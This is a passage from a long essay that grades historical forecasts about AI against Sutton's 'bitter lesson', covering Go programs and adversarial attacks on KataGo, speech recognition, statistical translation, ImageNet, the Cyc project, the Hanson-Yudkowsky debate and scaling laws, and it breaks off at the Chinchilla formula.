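The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the claim that these programs started from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he pointed out that people had designed the tree search and the convolutional structure, rather than the programs learning them from data. He concluded that AI needs more built-in machinery, and proposed candidates such as representations of objects, places and causes. He also doubted that success in a game with fixed rules and no hidden information would carry over to problems such as understanding language.

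Marcus is right that the program did not start from a blank slate. But his main example, tree search, is one of Sutton's two general methods, and because the same procedure works in Go, chess and shogi, it contains very little knowledge of any one game. Convolution supports his case better, because it builds in an assumption about space.

Later work also reduced what the designers had to supply. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2019) introduced DeepMind's MuZero, which searched with a model of the game it had learned, instead of using the rules to work out each position. MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go. It still relied on tree search, and its training games still ran on a correct simulator of Go.

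None of this settles Marcus's wider claim. A Go program can easily play millions of practice games and gets a clear result from each. Built-in knowledge is most useful where experience is scarce, so Go was unusually well suited to programs without it.

### KataGo and the price of generality

KataGo, a free program by David Wu, provides a rare measurement of how much game-specific knowledge helps. Like AlphaZero, it learns from self-play, but Wu added several improvements, which he described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, using about a fiftieth as much computation.

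Wu removed the main improvements one at a time and measured how much more training the program needed to reach the same strength. Two were specific to Go. Extra inputs about matters such as endangered groups cut the training needed by a factor of 1.55, and training the network to predict the final score and the owner of each point cut it by a factor of 1.65. The other four, which could help in many games, cut it by factors of 1.25 to 1.6.

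If the savings multiply, the Go-specific changes cut the computing needed for learning by a factor of about 2.6, and the general ones by a factor of about 3.6. Most of the gain came from better general methods. At Moravec's rate of a tenfold fall in prices every five years, cheaper computing would make up for a factor of 2.6 in about two years, though KataGo would benefit from the lower prices too. For a volunteer project with a small budget, the saving was well worth having. This fits Sutton's view that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, and explains why practical designers keep adding it.

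### Strategies that beat superhuman programs

KataGo also had a weakness that ordinary matches had not exposed. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, but human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

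The most effective attack gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved. More search helped only partly, and the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, learned the technique and beat top programs without a computer's help.

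Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Each worked against some known attacks but failed against a newly trained attacker.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions that people built to show the attack | 91% |
| Training defender and attacker against each other in repeated rounds | 81% |
| Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer | 78% |

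The transformer result suggests that convolution's focus on local patterns was not the main cause of the weakness. The attacks show that a program can be far stronger than any human in normal play and still misjudge a kind of position that rarely comes up in self-play. They don't show that the older, knowledge-based approach would have been safer, since hand-made examples did not solve the problem either. The outcome mark below is for normal play and would be different for play against the most damaging opponent.

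### Verdict

Hut and Hsu are judged on AlphaGo, and Sutton on AlphaGo Zero.

| Mark | Hut in 1997 | Hsu in 2007 | Sutton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Full | Full | Full |
| Date | None | Full | No date given |
| Mechanism | No method given | None | Full |
| Generality | Half | Half | Half |

Hut was right that a computer would eventually win, but his estimate of a hundred years was more than five times the actual wait of 19 years.

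Hsu was wrong about the method. Faster hardware was necessary, but he wanted to use it for brute-force search, and he dismissed the Monte Carlo approach that AlphaGo used. He also left out learning. His date was a good reason to work on Go in 2007, but a researcher who followed his design would probably have spent ten years on pruning and caching.

Sutton's full marks deserve less weight because he wrote in 2019, when he already knew the result. He gets half credit for generality because AlphaGo Zero's designers supplied the board's symmetries and a network structured to fit the board.

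## Speech, translation and image recognition

To learn speech recognition, translation or image recognition, programs need recordings, texts and pictures that people have made. They can't learn these tasks through self-play, as they can with Go. In the early 1970s, computers could read very little of that material, and most researchers instead wrote down what they knew about language and vision.

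### The speech contest of 1971 to 1976

In 1971 a study group chaired by Allen Newell, who had helped write Simon's 1957 speech, proposed a five-year research programme on understanding speech, which DARPA funded. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) lists the targets. A system had to understand connected speech, without pauses between words, from many speakers in a quiet room. It could use a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an artificial grammar. It had to misinterpret the meaning less than 10% of the time, within a limit of about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech.

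Newell's group also advised researchers to use many more kinds of knowledge, from the sounds of speech to grammar and meaning. Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) built two of the final systems, Hearsay-II and Harpy. The research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman built HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), and System Development Corporation (SDC) built a fourth.

| System in 1976 | Test sentences | Speakers | Words the grammar allowed next, on average | Meaning wrong | Million instructions per second of speech |
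|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |

Only Harpy clearly met the targets. Comparing it with HWIM is uneven, because HWIM's grammar allowed about six times as many possible next words. Harpy and Hearsay-II did the same task, answering questions about a collection of documents, such as "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?"

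Harpy contained a lot of hand-built knowledge. People wrote a grammar of the permitted sentences and rules for how sounds change where two words meet. Each word also had a graph of its possible pronunciations. A program took 13 hours on a PDP-10 to combine all this into one network of 15,000 points. Every path through the network was one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence. Harpy searched the network from left to right, keeping only the paths that matched the recording nearly as well as the best one. This method, beam search, usually examined about 3% of the network.

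Some of Harpy's knowledge came from data. *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), the doctoral thesis of its developer, Bruce Lowerre, describes partly automatic methods for learning pronunciations and sound patterns from recordings.

### How a hidden Markov model works

According to Sutton, hidden Markov models won the contest by relying on statistics and much more computation. The unseen states in such a model might be words or parts of sounds. The model has a probability for each possible next state, which depends only on the current state, and a probability for each sound that a state might produce. Given the sounds, the recogniser searches for the most probable sequence of states.

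In an invented example, a phrase starts with "tell" 80% of the time and "till" 20%. The next word is "Bob" (90%) or "dawn" (10%) after "tell", and "Bob" (20%) or "dawn" (80%) after "till". The first sound the recogniser receives has a probability of 30% if the word was "tell" and 50% if it was "till". The second sound has a probability of 40% if the word was "Bob" and 50% if it was "dawn".

| Phrase | Probability of the words | Probability of the sounds, given the words | Product |
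|---|---|---|---|
| tell Bob | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.086 |
| tell dawn | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.012 |
| till Bob | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.008 |
| till dawn | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.040 |

The recording sounds most like "till dawn", but the model chooses "tell Bob" because people say it much more often.

Real recognisers have too many states and time steps to list every chain. Because the next step depends only on the current state, the program can keep just the best path into each state at each step and discard the others. With 10 states and 100 steps there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible chains, but finding the best one takes only about 10 × 10 × 100 = 10,000 comparisons.

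### When the statistical methods took over

James Baker's Dragon, built at CMU during the contest and first demonstrated in April 1974, fits Sutton's description well. Reddy reports in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong over a range of tasks, compared with 69% for the earlier Hearsay-I, but ran roughly five to ten times slower.

But Harpy met the target after dropping Dragon's transition probabilities. Without them, the recogniser in the example would choose "till dawn". Harpy relied on its hand-written grammar to exclude unlikely sentences. It also used the least computation of the four finalists, less than a tenth of the budget. Erman and colleagues think it beat Hearsay-II partly because its compact network let it consider more alternatives, which supports the case for search. They also credit better rules for word boundaries and more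 thorough debugging.

Two later accounts are more favourable to Sutton. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), Frederick Jelinek calls Dragon clearly the best system in the programme. He ran IBM's speech group, which attended the meetings but did not compete. However, he remembers test sentences about ships, which was not Harpy's task, and Reddy gives no score for Dragon on the final 1,011-word task. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014), by Xuedong Huang, Baker and Reddy, counts Harpy itself as a hidden Markov system. This is partly a matter of definition, since Harpy's network resembles a hidden Markov model in which every permitted step is equally likely. But Harpy lacked the step probabilities that a statistical system would have learned from data.

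According to Rabiner, in *First-Hand*, hidden Markov models stayed within CMU and IBM until the end of the 1970s, partly because the early versions could handle only a fixed set of sound labels. Researchers at Bell Labs were introduced to the models in a series of lectures in 1980, then improved and publicised them. By the early 1990s, hidden Markov models were the preferred method for speech recognition. CMU's Sphinx-II, which used them, had the highest accuracy in DARPA's 1992 evaluation.

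A shortage of text had also held the method back, because it estimates the probabilities of word sequences by counting them. Brown and Mercer (2013), in *Twenty Years of Bitext*, recall how IBM's speech group looked for more text. Typists copied out about a million words of children's books, but the vocabulary was too large for the group's 1,000-word goal. Laser patents had a small enough vocabulary. The group later obtained about 100 million words of legal testimony, which IBM had paid hundreds of keypunch operators to enter during an antitrust case.

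Neural networks entered speech recognition by replacing the part of the hidden Markov system that estimates how well a sound fits a state. In 2011 Seide, Li and Yu of Microsoft used this method to cut the share of wrong words in transcripts of recorded telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. The networks also worked well with simpler descriptions of sound, so researchers abandoned some of their hand-designed processing. Later systems dropped the hidden Markov model. OpenAI's Whisper (2022) learned to turn sound into text from 680,000 hours of recordings, although its designers still supplied the sound on a frequency scale modelled on human hearing.

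### IBM's statistical translation

Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and others in Jelinek's group began working on translation in the late 1980s, while Jelinek was on holiday. A colleague had learned from a fellow passenger on a plane that Canada kept its parliamentary debates in computer-readable French and English. The group treated a French sentence *f* as a garbled version of an unknown English sentence *e*, and looked for the *e* that maximises

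P(f | e) × P(e).

*The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) calls the first factor the translation model and the second the language model. These factors correspond to the two middle columns of the "tell Bob" table. The translation model checks that the English has the same meaning as the French, and the language model checks that it is good English. The formula follows from Bayes' theorem, under which P(e | f) equals the product of the two factors divided by P(f). Because the French sentence is fixed, P(f) doesn't affect which *e* is best.

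The program learned word translations without a dictionary. Suppose it has only two pairs of phrases, *la maison* with "the house" and *la fleur* with "the flower". It first assumes that each French word is equally likely to come from either English word in its pair, so it splits one point for each French word evenly between the two. "The" gets a total of one point for *la* and half a point each for *maison* and *fleur*, so the program estimates that "the" becomes *la* 50% of the time. When it divides the points again using the new estimates, that figure rises to 60%, and the estimate that "house" becomes *maison* rises from 50% to 57%. Further rounds raise both estimates. This procedure, called expectation-maximisation, also trains hidden Markov models.

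Candide learned from 2.2 million sentence pairs. Training took about ten days on fifteen workstations, or 3,600 processor-hours. Its full translation model also included the probabilities that a word would move, disappear or become several words, as when "not" becomes *ne ... pas*.

Many specialists disliked the approach. An anonymous reviewer of the group's 1988 conference paper wrote that researchers had recognised by 1950 that the idea was mistaken, and that "the crude force of computers is not science". The conference accepted the paper anyway. Somers (1990) recalls that the reaction to Brown's panel talk at CMU was "hostile, to say the least". Brown remembers later workshops where his side discussed algorithms and the other side discussed grammar, and neither understood the other.

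ARPA, as DARPA was then called, had its evaluators score translations from 0 to 1 for fluency and for adequacy, which is how much of the original meaning they kept. The evaluation included Systran, a commercial program that some considered the best in the world.

| System | Fluency, 1992 | Fluency, 1993 | Adequacy, 1992 | Adequacy, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systran | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 |
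| Candide | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |

Candide produced better English than the other system but lost more of the meaning. Professional translators scored about 0.83 to 0.84, well ahead of both systems. Wilks (1993) opposed the statistical approach, but he made it possible for the argument to end by rejecting suggestions from his own side to abandon standard evaluations.

Candide also used more linguistics than its reputation suggests. Brown and Mercer took a two-week French course, and Mercer then entered the forms of 12,000 French verbs into the computer. The team added bilingual dictionaries, lists of names and rules that made the two languages look more alike, turning "my aunt's pen" into something closer to *le stylo de ma tante*. The rules helped because they reduced the number of different words the program had to learn. Brown says he and his colleagues had never opposed linguistics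 but hadn't known any.

In 1996 the two sides still disagreed. According to Knoblock (1996), one thought good translation needed large knowledge bases, and the other thought nobody could afford to build them. Google largely settled the commercial question in 2007 by replacing Systran with its own statistical system.

### The 2009 forecast about data

Three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, generalized from this success in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), arguing that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. Google had released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web text, a million times more than the collection one of them had admired as a student. The text was full of errors, but they thought its size more than made up for them. They also cited a program that fills gaps in photographs with pieces of other photographs.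 It worked poorly when it had thousands of photographs to draw on, but quite well with millions.

Their essay sets no deadline, but its advice is specific enough to check. They told researchers to use plentiful unlabelled data instead of waiting for experts to annotate it. Today's large language models begin their training this way. They also recommended memorising short word sequences and phrases, and distrusted abstract representations that don't correspond to words. They backed the wrong method here, because neural networks represent words as lists of numbers learned from data, and few of those numbers have a meaning anyone could name.

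Candide's training text contained 75 million different three-word sequences, and 71% of them occurred only once. This illustrates the weakness of memorising, because a system that counts sequences learns little from a phrase it has seen once and nothing from one it has never seen. A neural network can use what it has learned about similar phrases.

The neural system in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) had a BLEU score of 34.8 on a standard English-to-French test, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based system. BLEU measures overlap with human translations. In 2016 Google reported that its neural system made about 60% fewer errors than its phrase-based one on simple sentences, and began to replace the older system. Statistical phrase-based translation had been Google's main method for about nine years.

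### ImageNet in 2012

Computer vision researchers relied on hand-designed features for longer. In the annual ImageNet contest, programs had to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled pictures. A program could give five answers, and the judges counted an error if none was right. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, both from systems built on hand-designed features.

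In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional neural network, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet image recognition contest. Its error rate was 15.3%, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among its top five guesses. The runner-up, at 26.2%, combined several classifiers that used SIFT and other hand-designed features. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and trained for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Convolutional networks had existed since the 1980s, so the main changes were more labelled data, faster hardware and several improvements to training.

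Nobody seems to have published a numerical forecast for the 2012 ImageNet contest. If the error rate had fallen by as much as it did the year before, the winning entry would have had an error rate of about 23.4%. Most vision researchers apparently expected little from neural networks. Earlier that year, Yann LeCun withdrew a paper on convolutional networks from the field's leading conference after reviewers gave it low scores.

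Some specialists remained doubtful afterwards. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2014), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, recall a vigorous debate at the contest's workshop about whether the result would carry over to locating objects and drawing boxes around them. On an established benchmark for this task, their network scored 53.7%, compared with 35.1% for a system that used the same regions of each picture but hand-designed features. By 2015 the best ImageNet error rate was below 4%.

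### Brooks's reply to Sutton

Rodney Brooks argued in "A Better Lesson" that image recognition is a poor example for Sutton's argument. People designed convolution to build in an assumption about space, and Brooks thought that making a network learn that assumption from data would be pointless and would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. He also argued that people's work had only moved, to choosing the network's structure and training method and putting their knowledge into labelled data. He thought a fair comparison should count this work as well as the money and electricity used.

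ImageNet supports his point about labels, because almost 50,000 online workers sorted its pictures into categories specifically to train and test machines. The Canadian debates are a weaker example, because parliament would have paid its translators anyway.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) provided a direct test of his prediction about convolution in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They cut each picture into small squares and gave them to a transformer, which had to learn how the squares were arranged and which were relevant to each other. The designers still chose the squares. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, the transformer scored a few percentage points below comparable convolutional networks. With 300 million training pictures, it did slightly better than the best of them, getting 88.6% of its first answers right compared with 87.5%.

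Brooks was therefore right that convolution saves data, in this case by a factor of up to about 230. But he was wrong about computation, since the larger transformer took about 2,500 processor-days to train, compared with 9,900 for the convolutional network it beat.

In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021) raised a transformer's accuracy from 77.9% to 83.1% using ImageNet alone, mainly through a better training procedure that included showing the network altered copies of each picture. Choosing the alterations requires a person to know that, for example, a cropped or slightly recoloured dog is still a dog, so knowledge had moved into the training data, much as Brooks described. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) found that convolutional networks did about as well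 as transformers when both were trained with similar, very large amounts of computing power. That counts against Sutton's warning that built-in structure eventually holds systems back.

The need for labels has shrunk more slowly than some researchers hoped. In September 2014 Alexei Efros bet his colleague Jitendra Malik a gelato that, within a year, a system first trained without human labels would match Girshick's network at detecting objects. He lost, but by the end of 2019 such systems had caught up with those first trained on ImageNet's labels. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures and their accompanying text from the web, matched a well-known 2015 network on ImageNet without any of the contest's labelled training pictures.

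Brooks's strongest point is that human design never disappeared. But each task now needs less of it. SIFT was useful only for images, and Candide's verb tables only for French, whereas the transformer works for text, pictures and sound with modest changes. People's work has moved from individual tasks to methods that many tasks share, which is closer to what Sutton predicted than Brooks allows.

### Verdict

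The marks are for Sutton's claim, judged on the systems that lead each field today.

| Mark | Speech | Translation | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Full | Full | Full |
| Date | No date given | No date given | No date given |
| Mechanism | Full | Full | Full |
| Generality | Half | Half | Half |

General methods overtook hand-built knowledge by about 1992 in speech, 2007 in translation and 2012 in images. Sutton is right about speech as a whole but wrong about the 1970s contest, which Harpy, a system with a hand-written grammar, won using the least computation. Newell's group got its date right, since Harpy met the group's five-year target. Reddy was less accurate when he forecast in 1976 that a connected-speech system would cost \$20,000 within ten years. He and his co-authors concede that it took longer.

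Halevy and colleagues get full credit for outcome. They get half credit for mechanism because they were right about the importance of data but wrong about the importance of memorised phrases. Forecasts in all three fields get half credit for generality because people still design the networks and, in many speech systems, choose how to represent the audio input.

Translation is better evidence for Sutton's view than speech or image recognition, because Lenat and Feigenbaum had already conceded that speech and perception might be exceptions to their own view.

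## Cyc: the forecast that hand-written common sense would win

Douglas Lenat, who led the Cyc project, first worked on programs that learned. As a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s he wrote AM, which started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered the prime numbers but later stopped producing good new concepts. Its successor, Eurisko, could also revise its own rules of thumb. It helped Lenat win a war-game tournament in 1981, though he gave himself 60% of the credit, and eventually it stalled too. Lenat had expected computing time to be the obstacle, but after several thousand hours of running Eurisko on half a dozen subjects, he decided that it lacked the everyday knowledge people share. In 1984 he started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to write that knowledge down.

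### Why knowledge had to come first

Lenat wanted machines to learn, but thought they could do so quickly only if they already knew a lot. In a 1995 progress report, he wrote that "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows". One of his examples is a sentence in which Mary pours water into a kettle and, after the kettle whistles, pours the water into her cup. Japanese has different words for cold and hot water, so a translator into Japanese has to know that kettles heat water. A program would need many such facts before it could pick up more of them by reading.

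Writing facts by hand could break this circle, as an invented example shows. Suppose people can write 50,000 facts a year, and a program can add a tenth of what it already knows each year by reading. With 10,000 facts, it learns only 1,000 a year, so writing is 50 times faster. After ten years of writing, it has 500,000 facts and learns 50,000 a year, as many as people can write. From then on, reading adds more facts each year than writing does, and the difference keeps growing.

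Lenat and Feigenbaum also argued that faster computers would not remove the need for this work. A million people could not find a cure for cancer in a fifth of a second, they said, because each experiment takes months and its result determines what to try next. They answered those who hoped to train a network from scratch with the line "If only our neural net were big enough." They also argued that evolution has prepared babies' brains to learn, though babies may seem to learn from nothing.

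The argument's weak point is its assumption that the speed of learning depends on knowledge and hardly at all on computing power. If faster computers made reading a thousand times quicker in the example, reading would overtake writing facts by hand at 500 facts, which people could enter in about four days. Eurisko, Lenat's evidence against this, showed only that one method of learning had stopped improving. AlphaGo Zero began with random play and kept getting stronger as it played more games.

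### The forecast of 1987

"On the Thresholds of Knowledge" rests on three hypotheses. The Knowledge Principle is that a program does a complex task well mainly because of what it knows about that task. The Breadth Hypothesis is that in unexpected situations, a program must fall back on more general knowledge or draw analogies from distant fields. Without general knowledge, a program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose a rusty car with measles. The Empirical Inquiry Hypothesis is that researchers should test such ideas by building large programs that can surprise them.

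Lenat and Feigenbaum then proposed three stages over three decades. People would first write a broad base of knowledge by hand. The system would then learn mainly by reading, and finally make its own discoveries. They expected the first stage to take about a decade, 200 person-years and \$50 million, and to produce fewer than a million frames, or records about single concepts. They thought a million was about all a person knows. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky had suggested that people store four lasting memories an hour, which comes to 800,000 over the 200,000 hours before age 21. Cyc's own estimate was 30 frames for each of 30,000 encyclopedia articles, or 900,000. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought 20% to 50% of the million would be enough.

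They called the evidence for the Knowledge Principle "overwhelming", but said there was only a "moderate basis" for the three-stage programme. Lenat privately put the project's odds of success at between 10% and 20%, according to an account quoted in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*. If we take his forecast as 15%, its Brier score is about 0.02, which is excellent. He was much more confident that the alternatives would fail. In 1995 he wrote that programs for understanding language and for learning "would probably never scale up" without a base like Cyc's.

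### How Cyc reasons

By 1995 a prototype could check a company's personnel records for entries that made no sense, such as an employee hired before birth. Here is how Cyc could do this, using an invented record and simplified notation. One general rule says that people take part only in events that happen after they are born:

`(implies (participant ?EVENT ?PERSON) (later (date ?EVENT) (birthDate ?PERSON)))`

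The words beginning with a question mark are variables, so the rule covers every person and event. The program then reasons as follows:

1. The record says that Ms Ortiz was born in 1971 and hired in 1961.
2. Another rule says that a new employee takes part in the event of being hired.
3. By the general rule, the hiring must therefore have happened after 1971.
4. This contradicts the record, so the program flags the entry and can show each step.

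A programmer could check hiring dates with a single line of code, but Cyc's rule would also catch a wedding or graduation dated before someone's birth, without anyone having to think of those cases.

The rule has exceptions, because everyone takes part in their own birth. Cyc therefore treats most assertions as true by default and weighs the arguments for and against a conclusion. It also stores each assertion with the context in which it holds. People can't usually see each other's hearts, for example, but surgeons can during an operation. Lenat's team avoided numerical probabilities because dozens of people would have had to invent them for hundreds of thousands of rules.

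General rules save a lot of writing. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and one assertion that different occupations rarely overlap replaced about a million statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons". But general rules also make reasoning slow, because the program has many possible chains of rules to try. Cycorp, the company that took over Cyc in the mid-1990s, eventually used over 1,100 specialised reasoning modules. In 2010 Cycorp switched off the most general module because the system ran faster without it.

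### What became of the milestones

| Milestone | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles | 1993 | The team switched to encoding what the articles leave unsaid |
| A hand-written base of under a million frames | About 1997 | About 100,000 concepts and a million assertions by 1995, but by then the target had risen |
| Reading becomes faster than writing by hand | Mid-1990s | In a 2006 test by Cyc's researchers, about half the sentences a program translated into Cyc's language were correct |
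| Human-level breadth and depth of knowledge | About 2007 | Not reached |
| Discoveries beyond human knowledge | About 2017 | Not reached |

Lenat kept raising his estimate of how many rules Cyc would need, and each new estimate postponed the point at which anyone could call the forecast wrong. WIRED asked him in a 1994 interview, *CYC-O*, why the figure had risen from one million to two million and then four. He replied that his team had "drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are", and that another 20 to 40 million things had to go in over the next decade. In 2001 he expected volunteers on the internet to help raise the total to 100 million by 2007. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp*, from about 2005, describes unassisted reading as something he still hoped for.

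Yuxi Liu estimates in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) that Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions, took 2,000 person-years and cost \$200 million. That is ten times the labour and four times the money that Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected for the first stage. Adding an assertion cost about \$5 between 1990 and 2010, and about \$0.70 after 2015. At Moravec's rate, the price of computing would fall a millionfold in thirty years, while the cost of adding knowledge to Cyc fell about sevenfold. This strongly supports Sutton's point that people who rely on hand-built knowledge gain little from cheaper computing.

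### A failed forecast and a working product

Cyc found paying customers. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), the Cleveland Clinic used it to help find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could ask for "patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation), and the system was meant to explain why it chose each patient. Lenat later said the project needed 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions used to answer the clinic's questions were already in Cyc. If so, Cyc's broad knowledge base was useful in a specialised job, as the Breadth Hypothesis predicts. US government agencies paid for other work, including a database of terrorist groups and attacks.

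Outsiders have had little chance to check how well Cyc works. In 2015 Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both sympathetic to Cyc's approach, found that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. Several organisations had tested it but kept the results private. Cycorp has not published a score on the standard test of ambiguous pronouns, although Lenat often used sentences with ambiguous pronouns to show why programs need common sense. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but says that he never managed to use it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence on other researchers partly because it was a closed system.

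Secrecy may explain why few people used Cyc, but it doesn't explain why Cyc failed to learn by reading, since Cycorp's own staff had full access. The known applications resemble ordinary expert systems, which answer questions in one field using rules from specialists. They show that a company could sell hand-built knowledge for decades, but Cyc never fulfilled the forecast that such knowledge would lead to a machine that taught itself.

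### Lenat's last position

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) argued that large language models produce plausible answers that are not always correct, while Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and the source of each fact. The paper concluded that any trustworthy general AI would have to combine the two approaches. For example, a language model could translate English into Cyc's formal language, and Cyc could then check the reasoning.

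Combining Cyc with language models could make sense where people need to check each step, as in medicine. But Lenat had expected hand-written knowledge to come first and make it possible for a machine to understand English. By 2023 he and Marcus accepted that language models, which had learned from text without Cyc's help, often understood English better than Cyc did. Lenat had also said in 1995 that statistics about which words occur together could not settle what an ambiguous word meant, but models trained to predict words now routinely work this out.

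### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

In 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. They also disagreed about what would make it work. Hanson emphasised content, the stock of knowledge and specialised tools a system draws on, while Yudkowsky emphasised architecture, the general design that lets a system gather knowledge and improve itself.

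Hanson's post "I Heart Cyc", part of the collected debate by Yudkowsky, Hanson and colleagues, says Lenat learned from Eurisko that "architecture is overrated" and that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. A reader's comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes this account. Hanson thought Lenat's view was reasonable. If many people have to build content piece by piece, progress should be gradual and spread across many organisations. Yudkowsky thought that a few insights into design could let one project improve itself far beyond its rivals in "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

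In 2017, Yudkowsky claimed AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side because a fairly simple program had learned Go without human games. Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was unlikely to be the last one needed. Yudkowsky later claimed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as further evidence. Longterm Wiki quotes him as saying that Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many specific areas, with little carryover between them.

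Language models support part of each view. They depend on vast amounts of content, which fits Hanson's position, but they learn it by one general method, which fits Yudkowsky's view better and counts heavily against Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc. Progress has taken years and involved several competing companies, as Hanson expected. Yudkowsky predicted a sudden jump "at some point", so his forecast remains open.

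*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson's specific predictions were probably slightly better. According to the comment that quotes "I Heart Cyc", however, Hanson's model implied that deep learning could not work. Who did better depends on which predictions count most. Yudkowsky was closer to right about whether a machine can gain broad knowledge without people writing it in.

### Verdict

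The marks are for the forecast that Lenat developed from 1984 and published with Feigenbaum in 1987, judged against today's language models.

| Mark | Lenat |
|---|---|
| Outcome | None |
| Date | None |
| Mechanism | None |
| Generality | Half |

Lenat gets no credit for outcome, because language models, not Cyc, gained a broad command of everyday knowledge. The two have no shared test scores, but Cyc also fell short of its own milestones. He gets no credit for the date either, because Cyc would have needed human-level breadth by about 2017 to earn even half credit.

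The mechanism mark is the hardest to decide. Lenat was right that a capable system needs an enormous amount of knowledge and would get most of it by reading. But his distinctive claim was that people had to write a large share of that knowledge first, and the systems that succeeded skipped that stage. The forecast gets its half mark for generality because of the language models, as Moravec's did, and Cyc itself would get none.

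## Large language models: success for the forecast, or an exception to it?

Large language models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. In doing so, they have picked up much of the everyday knowledge that Cyc's staff had tried to write down. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected hand-built knowledge to work better in this area, so the models' success should be some of the best evidence for Sutton's claim. Buchanan (2026) treats it that way in *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*.

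Sutton himself disagrees. He thinks language models depend on human knowledge in the form of text, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

### How scaling laws work

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to the resources spent on training it. The usual measure of error is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls smoothly as a power of training compute. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, used a version that fits OpenAI's GPT-3 models:

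L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the formula predicts a loss of 1.73, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 18% (e^−1.73). With a thousand times more compute, the formula predicts a loss of 1.24, or a probability of about 29%. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the predicted loss by about a tenth.

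This formula can't hold forever, because it lets the loss fall to zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed another, known by the name of their model Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

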